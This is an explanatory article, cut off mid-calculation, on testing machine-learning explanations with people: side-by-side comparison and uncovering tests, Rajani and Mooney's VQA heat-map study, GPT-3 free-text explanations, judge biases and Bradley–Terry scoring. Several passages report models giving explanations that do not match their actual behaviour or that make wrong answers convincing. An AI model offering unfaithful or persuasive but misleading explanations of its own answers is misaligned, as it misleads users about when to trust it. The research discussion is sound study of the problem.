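# Testing machine explanations on people: side-by-side comparison and reaching the model's answer from the explanation alone

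## What these tests measure and the study that named them

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to show people why a machine-learning system gave a particular answer. Most current systems are neural networks, which compute an answer from millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can read the reason for an answer directly from those weights. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce an explanation along with the answer. The explanation may also be wrong or useless, and one way to find out is to have people use it in a task. In a comparison test, people see two explanations of the same answer and choose the better one. In an uncovering test, they see only the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and try to reach the system's answer from those parts.

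### Heat maps, extracted rationales and free text

A heat map gives each part of an image a weight for its importance to the model's answer, usually shown as colours laid over the picture. Each map explains one answer, so the same photograph can have several. Selvaraju and colleagues (2016) introduced a widely used way of making these maps in *Grad-CAM*. For a photograph with the question "What color is the firehydrant?", they drew separate maps for the answers "red", "yellow" and "yellow and red".

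An extracted rationale consists of words or sentences selected from the input text. In the Copenhagen doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) gives the example of a fact-checking claim for which the selected words could be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Sun points out that "Rodney" matters because the name occurs in both the claim and the evidence, a link that a list of single words does not show.

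A free-text explanation consists of sentences, such as "The body of the hydrant is red and only the cap is yellow." Chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps that a language model writes out before its answer, is one kind. Sentences can express relationships that a list of words cannot. They can also introduce information that isn't in the input, which makes them harder to check.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

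People who score an explanation may be judging its faithfulness, plausibility or usefulness. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what produced the model's answer. Plausibility is how convincing or reasonable it looks to people. Usefulness, which Sun calls utility, is whether it helps a reader do something, such as decide when to rely on the system. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that many researchers conflated faithfulness and plausibility, often without naming either. They also invented a case to show how far usefulness can differ from faithfulness.

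Suppose a system answers questions about a text and highlights some of the words as its explanation. When its answer is right, it highlights random content words, and when its answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. A person using the system soon learns to trust the answers that come with sensible-looking words and doubt the ones that come with punctuation, and so makes better decisions than before. The explanations pass a test of usefulness even though they are unfaithful by design, since the system picked the highlights at random. Jacovi and Goldberg admit that this case is extreme, but they argue that any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' performance.

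Real explanations can likewise be useful on average and still badly mislead a reader about a particular case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that language models' explanations of their own behaviour help other language models predict that behaviour. But in one dilemma about swerving for pedestrians, when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, the model chose to swerve, contrary to the explanation it had given.

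Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard for usefulness in *From Plausible to Actionable*. They argue that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so practical value depends on faithfulness. This is compatible with the punctuation example if we distinguish acting safely from merely benefiting. The user of the imaginary system benefits only as long as good-looking highlights coincide with right answers. If an update to the system broke that pattern, trusting the highlights as before would do harm, and the user couldn't tell from them that anything had changed.

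Jacovi and Goldberg think human judges cannot detect unfaithfulness. A person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so a human verdict on its quality measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg do leave room for another test, in which judges read an explanation and predict the model's answer, and researchers compare the predictions with the model's behaviour. This is better evidence than people's opinions of the explanation, but as the punctuation case shows, people can succeed at a task for reasons unrelated to how the model works.

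### The model's answer is not always the correct answer

*Explainable Improved Ensembling for Natural Language and Vision*, Rajani's 2018 doctoral thesis, gives the fullest account of the two tests. It includes a photograph of a tennis player. Two of the three systems answered "tennis". The third answered "baseball", and its heat map was brightest around the player's foot and the ground.

If that third map is faithful, it shows what the model based its wrong answer on, which is exactly what an engineer looking for the cause of the error would want. A judge who can see the sport is tennis will probably still think it a poor map, because a foot and a patch of ground are poor evidence for any sport, but that is a fault in the answer. The judge would prefer a map centred on the racket, which would mislead the engineer about the cause of the error.

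Oana-Maria Camburu, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for solving the task, since the correct argument exists independently of any model. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that evaluators must be able to explain wrong answers just as they explain right ones. They want correct answers kept out of faithfulness tests altogether, because those answers bring in people's ideas of what the model ought to have done. Their second paper of 2020, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, also defines plausibility in terms of the model's answer, as how convincingly the explanation supports that answer, whether or not it is right. A high plausibility score can therefore go to an explanation that makes a wrong answer convincing. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite recent studies in which people found language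 models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong, and such explanations may leave readers less able to catch the error.

The distinction also affects scoring. Rajani defines the uncovering test by whether a judge can reach the same answer as the model, but the thesis counts a success when the judge picks the correct answer. The two rules agree when the model is right, but not in the baseball case, where a judge who saw only the foot and the ground and guessed "baseball" would have matched the model's answer and scored zero. In the comparison test, Rajani set aside the cases in which most judges thought the answer was wrong. Neither procedure was therefore well suited to testing explanations of errors, which are arguably the explanations people need most.

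### Where the two tests fit

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divided evaluation methods into three types, a division researchers still use. In the first, specialists do their real work with the explanations, as when doctors make diagnoses. In the second, ordinary participants do simplified tasks, which cost less and allow larger groups. Whether success on a simplified task predicts success on the real one is an open question, which Doshi-Velez and Kim listed among the problems for the field to solve. In the third, no people take part, and a formula is used as a proxy for explanation quality.

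They gave three examples for the middle group. In binary forced choice, judges see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, judges see an input and an explanation and predict the model's answer, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, judges see the input, the explanation and the answer, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different answer.

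The last of these now has two forms that share a name. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had judges predict the model's answer to an input that someone else had edited, because creative edits are hard to collect in large numbers. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) stays closer to the original test by having users edit an attribute themselves until the model's answer changes.

| Test | What judges see | What judges do |
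|---|---|---|
| Binary forced choice, including the comparison test | Two explanations of one answer | Pick the better explanation |
| Forward simulation | The whole input, with an explanation | Predict the model's answer |
| Uncovering test | Only the top-ranked parts of the input | Try to reach the answer |
| Counterfactual simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed it | Input, answer and explanation | Say what change would alter the answer |
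| Counterfactual simulation, as Hase and Bansal ran it | An explained answer, then an edited input | Predict the model's answer to the edited input |

The comparison test is the same as binary forced choice, which Doshi-Velez and Kim described as a basic, quantitative check of face validity. That description fits because the result is a judge's preference, which no fact about the model can prove wrong.

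The uncovering test is harder to classify. It resembles forward simulation in that judges must produce an answer, and Doshi-Velez and Kim defined that category broadly. They included a test for topic models, programs that sort words into themes, in which people try to tell the model's true output from a corrupted version. But forward simulation gives judges the whole input, and the uncovering test withholds most of it. It measures sufficiency, whether the evidence an explanation selects is enough by itself to reach the answer. Sufficiency can also be tested automatically, by feeding the selected evidence back to the model and checking whether it still gives the same answer. Replacing the model with a person changes what the score means, because a patch of texture may be enough for a neural network and mean nothing to a judge. A judge may also recognise an object from a fragment that played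 no part in the network's answer.

### The study by Rajani and Mooney

The names come from work at the University of Texas at Austin on visual question answering (VQA), which means answering a question about a photograph with a word or short phrase. In a workshop paper, *Ensembling Visual Explanations for VQA*, Rajani and Mooney (2017) had judges compare heat maps side by side but did not name the procedure. The terms "comparison metric" and "uncovering metric" appeared in a book chapter, *Ensembling Visual Explanations* (Rajani and Mooney, 2018), and Rajani's thesis of the same year describes both in detail. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged each case, with 100 random image-question pairs for each variant in the workshop paper and 200 in the thesis.

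The explanations came from three VQA systems of 2015 and 2016:

- LSTM, an early baseline that takes its name from the long short-term memory network it uses to encode the question. It multiplies that encoding, number by number, with an encoding of the image.
- HieCoAtt, which computes attention weights (numbers for how much each element counts) over image regions and over the question, at the level of words, phrases and the whole sentence.
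- MCB, which combines image and question through a compressed form of the outer product, so that every number in one encoding can interact with every number in the other. It won the 2016 VQA challenge.

Grad-CAM supplied a heat map for each system. It starts from the feature maps of a convolutional layer, which are grids of numbers recording where in the image the network has responded to some visual pattern. For an answer $c$ with score $y^c$, Grad-CAM works out how strongly that score depends on each feature map $A^k$, averaged over the $Z$ cells of the grid, and then adds the maps together in those proportions:

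$$a_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad H^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k a_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU function turns negative values into zero, so the map $H^c$ keeps only the regions that raise the score for this answer. Software then stretches the small grid to the size of the photograph.

Rajani and Mooney wanted an explanation for an ensemble, a fourth system that chooses among the answers of the other three. A separate classifier makes the choice, using the systems' confidence scores together with information such as the type of question and how far the three heat maps agree. The ensemble has no feature maps of its own for Grad-CAM to work on, so they built its heat map out of the others. Their first recipe, the weighted average (WA), uses only the set $K$ of systems whose answer matches the ensemble's:

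$$E_{ij} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} w_k A^k_{ij}$$

Here $A^k$ is the finished heat map of system $k$. The weights $w_k$ are based on each system's validation accuracy and add up to one. Setting values below a threshold $t$ to zero removes faint noise.

The penalized weighted average (PWA) also uses the set $M$ of systems that disagree, and subtracts their maps $I^m$:

$$E_{ij} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\sum_{m \in M}\left(w_k A^k_{ij} - w_m I^m_{ij}\right)$$

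The threshold applies to each difference, and the weights now add up to one across all three systems. In one of the study's examples, MCB, HieCoAtt and the ensemble answer "red", while LSTM answers "white". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the weights are 0.4 for MCB, 0.35 for HieCoAtt and 0.25 for LSTM, the threshold is 0.2, and a point has a value of 0.9 in MCB's map and 0.8 in HieCoAtt's. If the point's value in LSTM's map is zero, the differences are 0.36 and 0.28. Both are above the threshold, so the point gets their average, 0.32. If its value in LSTM's map is also 0.8, each difference drops by 0.2, both fall below the threshold, and the point gets zero. WA would give the point the same value in both cases.

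The subtraction assumes, as Rajani states, that a system that disagrees with the ensemble is highlighting irrelevant parts of the image. This is sometimes true, but a system can also pick out the right object and get its colour wrong, in which case PWA removes good evidence. Both methods also have a problem with faithfulness, because neither formula uses the classifier that chose the ensemble's answer. A combined map may be a sensible summary of the agreeing systems' maps without explaining why the classifier chose that answer.

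People helped make the maps as well as judge them. For the thesis, Rajani showed crowd workers maps for 50 validation examples at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.25 and asked which version highlighted the right amount of the right regions. Based on their choices, Rajani set the threshold at 0.15 for HieCoAtt and 0.2 for every other system. Because every system's maps were tuned this way, the tuning did not obviously favour the ensemble, but it fitted all the maps to human preferences before testing began.

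The new tests arose from dissatisfaction with overlap scores, which measure how closely a machine's explanation matches a person's. Rajani objected that people and neural networks often rely on different parts of an image even when they give the same answer. Selvaraju and colleagues had found a correlation of only 0.136 between Grad-CAM maps and maps of human attention, on 1,374 image-question pairs. This was better than chance, as they reported, but it also means that a faithful map could score badly because it doesn't resemble a human one. Rajani also objected that if researchers reward resemblance to human explanations, they will get systems that produce convincing rationalizations and gain unearned trust.

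Human expectations still affect the test without a human-made reference, because every judge has some idea of where the evidence should be. Rajani concedes much of this near the end of the thesis, acknowledging that the uncovering test arguably shows only that an explanation is plausible or relevant, and that judges in a comparison test might prefer the explanation that makes the model look better over the one that reflects what it did.

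## Asking people which of two explanations is better

In a comparison test, the judging takes seconds. Most of the work is choosing the cases and deciding how to present them, because small decisions at this stage can favour one system.

### Choosing the cases and putting the question

Rajani drew image-question pairs at random from the test set of the VQA challenge. For each pair, judges compared the ensemble's heat map with that of a component system that had given the same answer. The answers had to match so that judges would choose between only the maps. If the ensemble had answered "tennis" and the other system "baseball", a judge who could see a tennis player would probably choose the "tennis" map, whatever it highlighted. When several systems agreed with the ensemble, Rajani picked one at random with equal probability, so nobody could select a weak one.

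The same-answer rule also excludes many of the cases in which the systems differ most. All three component systems agreed with the ensemble on about half of the VQA test set, and exactly two agreed on about a quarter. When systems disagree often, fewer questions are left to compare, and those are probably the easier ones.

The judges saw the ensemble's answer and chose which of the two explanation maps "highlights the part of the image that best supports the answer to the question". They need the answer because a map can be good evidence for the colour of a hydrant but poor evidence for the street it stands in. However, knowing the answer can also lead them to see support in a vague patch of colour from which they would otherwise have learned nothing.

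The judges were asked which map better supported the answer, so a win doesn't show whether the system used that support. Rajani and Mooney called the winning maps "superior" in their 2017 workshop paper, and the thesis calls them "more interpretable". Both descriptions go beyond what the judges were asked.

Judges also received detailed instructions with an example of a good visualization. This helps people who have never seen a heat map, but an example that fits tightly around one object may also teach them to prefer tight maps.

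Besides the two maps, judges could choose "cannot decide" or "wrong answer". Without the first option, an undecided judge has to guess, and guesses pull the result towards an even split. The second lets judges object to the answer itself. Without it, a judge who thinks the answer is wrong has to pick a map that supports it, and may pick almost at random or for making the mistake look less foolish.

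### Counting the votes

Each case went to the option that most of its three workers chose. With four options, all three can choose differently, and Rajani put those cases in a "no agreement" category. Majority voting smooths out one careless worker, but it also widens the winning margin. If each worker independently prefers map A with a probability of 0.6, at least two of the three will prefer it in about 65% of cases:

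$$0.6^3 + 3(0.6^2)(0.4) \approx 0.65$$

Percentages based on majorities therefore look a little more decisive than percentages based on single votes, and readers should not compare the two directly.

Rajani reports an agreement of 88% among the judges without explaining the calculation. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who toss coins will agree half the time. Many researchers use Krippendorff's alpha instead, which corrects for this:

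$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same votes fell on the cases at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If Rajani's 88% is the share of worker pairs who chose the same option, and workers chose each map about equally often, alpha would be about 0.76, which would be high for a subjective judgment.

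### How the ensemble's heat maps fared

In the 2017 pilot, judges preferred the ensemble's map 63% of the time and the single system's map 35% of the time. The remaining 2% were cases with no agreement or a wrong answer. The thesis gives separate results for the weighted average (WA) and the version that subtracts the maps of disagreeing systems (PWA).

| Ensemble's map | Single system | Ensemble preferred (%) | Single system preferred (%) | Cannot decide (%) |
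|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA | LSTM | 58 | 36 | 3 |
| WA | HieCoAtt | 62 | 27 | 6 |
| WA | MCB | 52 | 41 | 2 |
| PWA | LSTM | 64 | 28 | 3 |
| PWA | HieCoAtt | 69 | 26 | 1 |
| PWA | MCB | 61 | 35 | 1 |

The other 3 to 5% of cases had no majority. Rajani found every lead statistically significant except the narrowest, WA over MCB. MCB carries the largest weight in the average, so the WA and MCB maps will often look alike, and judges may have had little reason to prefer one over the other.

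PWA has the higher scores in the table, but it works only when at least one system disagrees with the ensemble, while WA also covers cases in which all three agree. A fairer comparison uses only the cases in which exactly two systems agreed with the ensemble. In those cases, the judges preferred PWA to the single system by 71% to 24%, and WA to the single system by 62% to 31%, so subtracting the dissenting map seems to have made the explanations more appealing to them.

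It is harder to say why. When only one system agreed with the ensemble, PWA took that system's map and subtracted the other two systems' maps from it. In those cases, the judges were comparing the original map with a trimmed copy, and they preferred the copy by 59% to 36%. The subtraction may have removed irrelevant regions, or people may simply like maps with less clutter; the votes fit both explanations equally well.

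### GPT-3 against crowd workers

The same design works for free-text explanations. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations from GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, with those crowd workers had written for three existing datasets. The explanations in CoS-E and ECQA are for answers to multiple-choice questions about common sense, while those in e-SNLI are for judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For 250 random items from each dataset, three judges on Mechanical Turk saw the item, its answer and two explanations, and chose the better explanation or declared a tie.

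One question was what results from applying for a job, and the answer was "being employed". The CoS-E explanation was "being employed applying for job". The ECQA worker wrote that applying leads to an interview and then a job, and may not lead to the other options. GPT-3's explanation was that applying for a job can result in being employed, "which is a positive outcome". This did little more than restate the answer, but all three judges preferred it to the CoS-E explanation, and two of the three preferred it to the ECQA one.

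GPT-3 learned the task from 8 to 24 worked examples in its prompt. The examples came from the crowd workers' explanations in the first round, and Wiegreffe and colleagues wrote their own for the second.

| Dataset | Who wrote the examples | GPT-3 preferred (%) | Tie (%) | Crowd preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | Crowd workers | 44.8 | 34.9 | 20.3 |
| CoS-E | Researchers | 78.9 | 13.9 | 7.2 |
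| ECQA | Crowd workers | 34.4 | 12.9 | 52.7 |
| ECQA | Researchers | 45.7 | 9.7 | 44.5 |
| e-SNLI | Crowd workers | 24.8 | 11.6 | 63.6 |
| e-SNLI | Researchers | 40.7 | 9.7 | 49.6 |

These percentages match a count of all 750 individual votes per comparison, so majority voting did not raise them as it did Rajani's figures. Alpha ranged from 0.2 to 0.5, so the judges often disagreed about particular items.

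In a further round, GPT-3 wrote five explanations for each item, and a second model, trained on people's verdicts, picked the best one. Judges now preferred GPT-3's explanations to ECQA's by 70.1% to 19.9%, but agreement between judges was very low (alpha = 0.05), so knowing one judge's vote on an item was almost no help in predicting another's. Such a result can support a claim about GPT-3's explanations in general but be a poor guide to which explanation is better for a given item.

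Whether an explanation wins also depends on what it is compared with. Many CoS-E explanations are barely grammatical, and GPT-3, when given the better examples, won or tied 93% of the votes against them. When other judges had to say whether a GPT-3 explanation was acceptable without comparing it to another, all three accepted it for only 46.3% of the common-sense questions and 31.5% of the sentence pairs.

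The judges in this study saw the dataset's correct answer, and GPT-3 had to explain that answer whether or not it would have chosen it. The researchers did not limit the study to items GPT-3 got right because they thought this might overestimate the quality of its explanations. In pilot studies, they had found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer, so they told judges to treat the given answer as correct even if they disagreed with it, and hid the other options to make this easier. This deals with disputed answers more thoroughly than Rajani's "wrong answer" option, which removes a case only when most of the judges object.

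The drawback is that the explanations no longer explain the model's own answer. When GPT-3 chose its own answers, it was right on 50.8% of the common-sense questions and 46% of the sentence pairs, so about half of its explanations supported an answer it would not have given. In a separate study, people rated explanations one at a time, and these scored about as well as the rest on most qualities. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that GPT-3's explanations were not faithful enough for real-world use. Judges in a comparison test could not have detected the mismatch, because they never learned what GPT-3 would have answered.

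### Order, identity, length and neatness

Some people favour the option on the left or the one they see first, especially when they are tired or see little difference. Suppose two maps are equally good, and judges take the left-hand map out of habit in 20% of cases and split evenly in the rest. A system whose map is always on the left will then win by 60% to 40%. If the researchers shuffle the sides, the habit adds noise but favours neither system. Rajani does not mention shuffling the maps. If the ensemble's map was always on the left, a weaker habit than the one in this example could account for its lead of 52% to 41% over MCB, though hardly for its lead of 69% to 26% over HieCoAtt.

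Judges may also be more lenient toward an explanation if they know it comes from a famous model or from the researchers' own system. Hiding the names is easy, but judges can still recognize a system by its habitual style or unusual format.

*VISEXMEM* (Roy, Leiter and Eger, 2026) took precautions against both problems. It introduced a system that scores how well a caption fits an image and then explains its score, and compared its explanations with those of three other systems, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on 300 image-caption pairs. Judges saw the four explanations labelled A, B, C and D, without the systems' names, and the order changed from one pair to the next.

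Some of the systems also highlight the parts of the image they cite as evidence. Judges saw those highlights only after rating all four texts, and the software then locked the text ratings. Without the lock, a judge might have gone back and raised a text's score because a neat box around the right object made it more convincing. The highlights would also have shown which texts came from systems that produce them.

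Roy and colleagues had judges rate explanations from 1 to 5 instead of choosing the better of two. For usefulness, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.85 and VisExMEM 4.75, compared with 3.65 and 2.13 for the two older systems. The judges were three master's students. On the 30 pairs they all rated, their agreement was moderate, at 0.59 on weighted kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. The study also has no same-answer rule. Each system explained its own verdict on the caption, so a judge who marked an explanation as incorrect may have been judging the verdict instead.

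Shuffling the explanations and hiding names don't remove differences in the explanations themselves, such as length. A longer text can look more thorough or more tedious, depending on what else the judge can see. ECQA's workers had explained why the other options were wrong as well as why the correct one was right. Wiegreffe and colleagues hid the other options, which made that part of the text of little use to the judges, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the results slightly against ECQA. In their separate rating study, judges often marked ECQA's explanations as having too much information. Researchers could set a word limit or pair texts of similar length, but either could hide the advantage of a system whose explanations are better because they include more.

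For written text, neatness means fluency. Wiegreffe and colleagues told judges in the comparison test to ignore minor grammar and spelling mistakes. In the rating study, judges also marked each explanation as acceptable or not. Acceptability correlated most strongly with grammar (0.31) and hardly at all with whether the explanation added anything new (0.05). All the correlations were modest, so grammar alone does not explain the verdicts.

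A version of the selection model that was given only the explanations, without the question or the answer, chose an explanation that all three judges had accepted for 47.3% of the common-sense questions. Random choice did so for 30.6%, and the full model, which was also given the question and answer, for 59.9%. Much of what makes an explanation acceptable to people is apparently visible in its wording alone.

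How neat a heat map looks depends partly on how it is drawn. Rajani reports better results with thresholds that crowd workers had picked for each system's maps than with one threshold for all. The threshold doesn't change how a system reaches its answer, so part of the preference was for a way of drawing maps. A cautious researcher would give both maps the same colours, smoothing and highlighted area. This removes the advantage of looking tidier, but it may also hide a real difference if one system relies on a smaller part of the image.

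The choice of judges can also bias the results. Wiegreffe and colleagues made workers pass a qualifying exam and later removed those who worked implausibly fast. They also removed workers whose removal substantially improved alpha, and had others redo the items. This excludes people who click at random, but it can also exclude careful people with unusual taste, and it raises the agreement the researchers report.

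### Preferred explanations and better decisions

Even a well-run vote records what people find convincing, and they may make worse decisions with the explanation they prefer. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, using photographs of meals. Two simulated AIs judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients, and each was right 75% of the time. One gave "inductive" explanations, which showed four photographs of meals that the AI considered similar. The other gave "deductive" explanations, which listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Everyone saw 12 meals with each kind of explanation and then said which AI they preferred.

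In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. Afterwards, 62% said they would prefer the AI that showed similar meals if they had to assess fat content. In the second experiment, 65 people assessed the fat content themselves with the help of the AI's recommendation and explanation. This time 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, even though the explanations were nearly the same as in the first experiment. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

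People's preferences also failed to predict which explanation would better help them catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, people in the second experiment were right 63% of the time with similar meals and 48% of the time with ingredient lists, which most of them preferred. In one case, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the four photographs of similar meals revealed the mistake. When the AI was right, people were right 78% of the time with similar meals and 81% with ingredient lists, a difference that was not significant.

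Since the AI was right three times out of four, overall accuracy was about 74% with similar meals and 73% with ingredient lists. Following the majority's preference would therefore have barely lowered average accuracy. The harm occurs only when the AI is wrong, but in medicine or law those may be the cases that matter most.

Buçinca and colleagues think that effort explains the reversal. People who had to predict the AI's decision needed to study the explanations, and they preferred the kind that took less thought. People making their own decision could skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. A small third study fits this account. Eleven people did the realistic task while thinking aloud, which makes skimming harder, and eight preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction experiment.

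As in the prediction experiment, judges in a comparison test have nothing to do except look at explanations. But they consider one answer at a time, whereas Buçinca and colleagues asked people which AI they would rather use. Their study is still a good reason not to assume that the winner of a side-by-side vote will also win among busy people with decisions to make, though because of this difference it doesn't prove that such votes mislead.

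A comparison test also cannot show that the winning explanation is better than no explanation. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, compared answers with and without explanations, using 160 people and several VQA systems that write out their explanations. The systems answered questions about images in full colour and in greyscale, and the researchers kept only items that a system got right in colour and wrong in greyscale. Participants always saw the colour image and did not know about the greyscale copies. Half of them saw only the systems' answers, and the other half also saw the explanations. All participants rated the system's abilities on scales from 1 to 5.

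The explanations raised every rating, including the one for recognising colours, although Sieker and colleagues had expected them to reveal that colour was missing. For one system working on real photographs without colour, the colour rating rose from 1.73 to 2.36, and the rating for overall competence rose from 1.64 to 1.96. The scores remained low, so people did notice that the answers were wrong. One explanation included the phrase "a large yellow shiny cylinder", although the system had received no colour information and had apparently taken the word "yellow" from the question.

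A side-by-side comparison of two explanations of this kind would produce a winner, but it would not show whether people judge the system more accurately without either one. Researchers can test this by giving a separate group only the answers, as Sieker and colleagues did.

### When a preference is what the researcher needs

Preference tests are cheap, which helps when comparing many versions of a system. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' study, a side-by-side judgment took workers about 30 seconds and cost $0.12, while a full set of ratings for a single explanation took a minute and cost $0.25. At $0.12 per judgment, 250 items with three judges each cost $90.

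Buçinca and colleagues concede that realistic tasks are expensive and could slow research, but their own realistic experiment recruited 113 people at $5 each, about $565 in all. Designing a task with known right answers and realistic errors costs more, as does paying specialists when the task calls for doctors or lawyers. For simple tasks that any adult can do, cost is a weak reason to ask people only which explanation they prefer.

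Comparisons are also sensitive to differences between explanations. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' study, GPT-3's share of the votes in comparisons with CoS-E rose from 44.8% to 78.9% between the first two rounds, though only the examples in its prompt changed. Ratings can miss such differences when most explanations score near the top of the scale, as the best two did in Roy and colleagues' study. A judge who would give both a 5 may still be able to say which is better. But a trivial difference in polish can also produce a clear win, so it helps to ask judges for a reason or to rate particular qualities as well.

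Sometimes an explanation only needs to be one that readers accept. Wiegreffe and colleagues hoped that GPT-3 could replace crowd workers as a source of explanations for datasets. The correct answers were already known, and nobody would read the explanations to find out how GPT-3 worked, so it made sense to train the selection model on people's approval. The same would hold for a textbook publisher who wants clear explanations of answers that an expert has checked.

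Approval is a poor target when readers use the explanation to decide whether to believe the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues warn that the trust such explanations create may be unwarranted, and Buçinca and colleagues recommend using preferences alongside measures of performance. Their experiment suggests adding cases in which the system's answer is wrong to a comparison test, and counting how often people notice the error with each kind of explanation.

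## Turning pairwise choices into scores and rankings

The simplest score in a comparison test is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges chose a method's explanation. It is easy to interpret when two methods are compared many times and judges nearly always have a preference. When ties are frequent, samples are small or there is a third method, researchers have to decide how to analyze the data, and their decisions can change the result.

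### What to do with ties

Researchers can drop ties, split them or model them. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), which ranks language models by the pictures they plan in words, drops ties and counts only the comparisons with a winner. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split ties in researchers' votes on AI answers to scientific questions, giving each side half a win. Modelling ties means giving them their own probability, using the formula below.

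The choice matters a good deal in *Discrete Subgraph Sampling for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering* (Tilli and Vu, 2024). The system in this study answers questions about a picture from a scene graph, a network of the objects in the picture and the relations between them. It selects a few objects from the graph and answers from those, so the selection also serves as the explanation. Sixty people each compared 18 pairs of explanations made by three selection methods, AIMLE, SIMPLE and IMLE. Both explanations in a pair always had the same number of objects, so people could not prefer one for being longer or neater.

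AIMLE won 226 of its comparisons, lost 155 and tied 339. Its win rate is 31% if ties count as failures to win, 59% if they are dropped, and 55% if each counts as half a win. The 59% covers only comparisons in which judges had a preference, so reporting it alone hides the fact that nearly half ended in ties. Counting ties as half-wins includes them but pulls every result towards 50%. In Rajani's study, the choice makes little difference because few cases ended without a winner. The weighted-average map (WA) beat MCB's map by 52% to 41%, which gives WA a win rate between 55% and 56% whether we drop the remaining cases or count them as half-wins.

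### Testing a lead with the sign test

A lead of 52% to 41% could be luck. The sign test drops the ties and asks how often a lead at least this large would turn up if every remaining item were the toss of a fair coin. If the leading method won $w$ of $n$ items, the probability is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=w}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{2^n}$$

The 2 is there because the other method could just as easily have had the lucky run. By convention, researchers call a result significant if $p$ is below 0.05.

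The test requires counts, but Rajani's thesis gives percentages. Each kind of ensemble map had 200 image-question pairs, but the thesis does not give the number for each pairing. The percentages are strong evidence if every pairing had 200 items, but much weaker evidence if the 200 were split among three systems, which would leave about 67 per pairing.

| Comparison | Items in the pairing | Won and lost by WA | p |
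|---|---|---|---|
| WA and MCB | 200 | 104 and 82 | 0.12 |
| WA and MCB | 67 | 35 and 27 | 0.37 |
| WA and LSTM | 200 | 116 and 72 | 0.002 |
| WA and LSTM | 67 | 39 and 24 | 0.08 |

WA's lead over MCB is not significant with either 200 or 67 items, which agrees with the thesis. Its lead over LSTM is significant with 200 items but not with 67, and 67 seems the more natural reading because Rajani picked one system per item. Rajani did report this lead as significant, using t-tests, which compare averages, "across several batches" of items, but nobody can repeat the calculation without the batch sizes. The other four leads in the thesis, WA's over HieCoAtt and the penalized version's over all three systems, remain significant even with 67 items each.

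### The Bradley–Terry model

When three or more methods are compared, each method's win rate depends on its opponents. A method that wins 60% of its comparisons against strong rivals may be better than one that wins 70% against weak ones. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*.

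The model gives each method $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that its chance of winning is proportional to that strength:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

Dividing this by the chance that $j$ wins gives the odds, $\pi_i/\pi_j$. If we write $\theta_i$ for the logarithm of $\pi_i$, the logarithm of the odds is simply the difference $\theta_i - \theta_j$. Turning the log-odds back into a probability gives the logistic function:

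$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

A difference of 0 means an even contest, a difference of 1 means that $i$ wins 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Software finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Only differences count, so adding 5 to every $\theta$ doesn't change the predicted win rates, and researchers usually set one method's $\theta$ to zero. For the same reason, the top method in a Bradley–Terry ranking may still be a poor one. Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that two people can make identical choices even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all.

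We can apply this to data from *Concept Induction using LLMs* (Barua, Widmer and Hitzler, 2024), which compared three ways of explaining how one group of photographs differs from another, for example supermarkets from restaurants. Each explanation was a list of seven concepts. One list came from people who had looked at the photographs. Another came from ECII, a program that takes labels for the objects in the photographs and searches Wikipedia's category hierarchy for concepts that fit one group and not the other. GPT-4 generated the third from the same labels. 265 judges passed the attention checks. Each judge saw 15 of the 45 pairs of groups and made all three comparisons between lists for each pair, with no option to declare a tie, giving 3,975 choices per comparison.

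Judges preferred the human lists to ECII's by 3,282 to 693, and to GPT-4's by 2,762 to 1,213. With ECII fixed at zero, the first result puts the human lists at

$$\theta_{\text{human}} = \ln\frac{3282}{693} \approx 1.56$$

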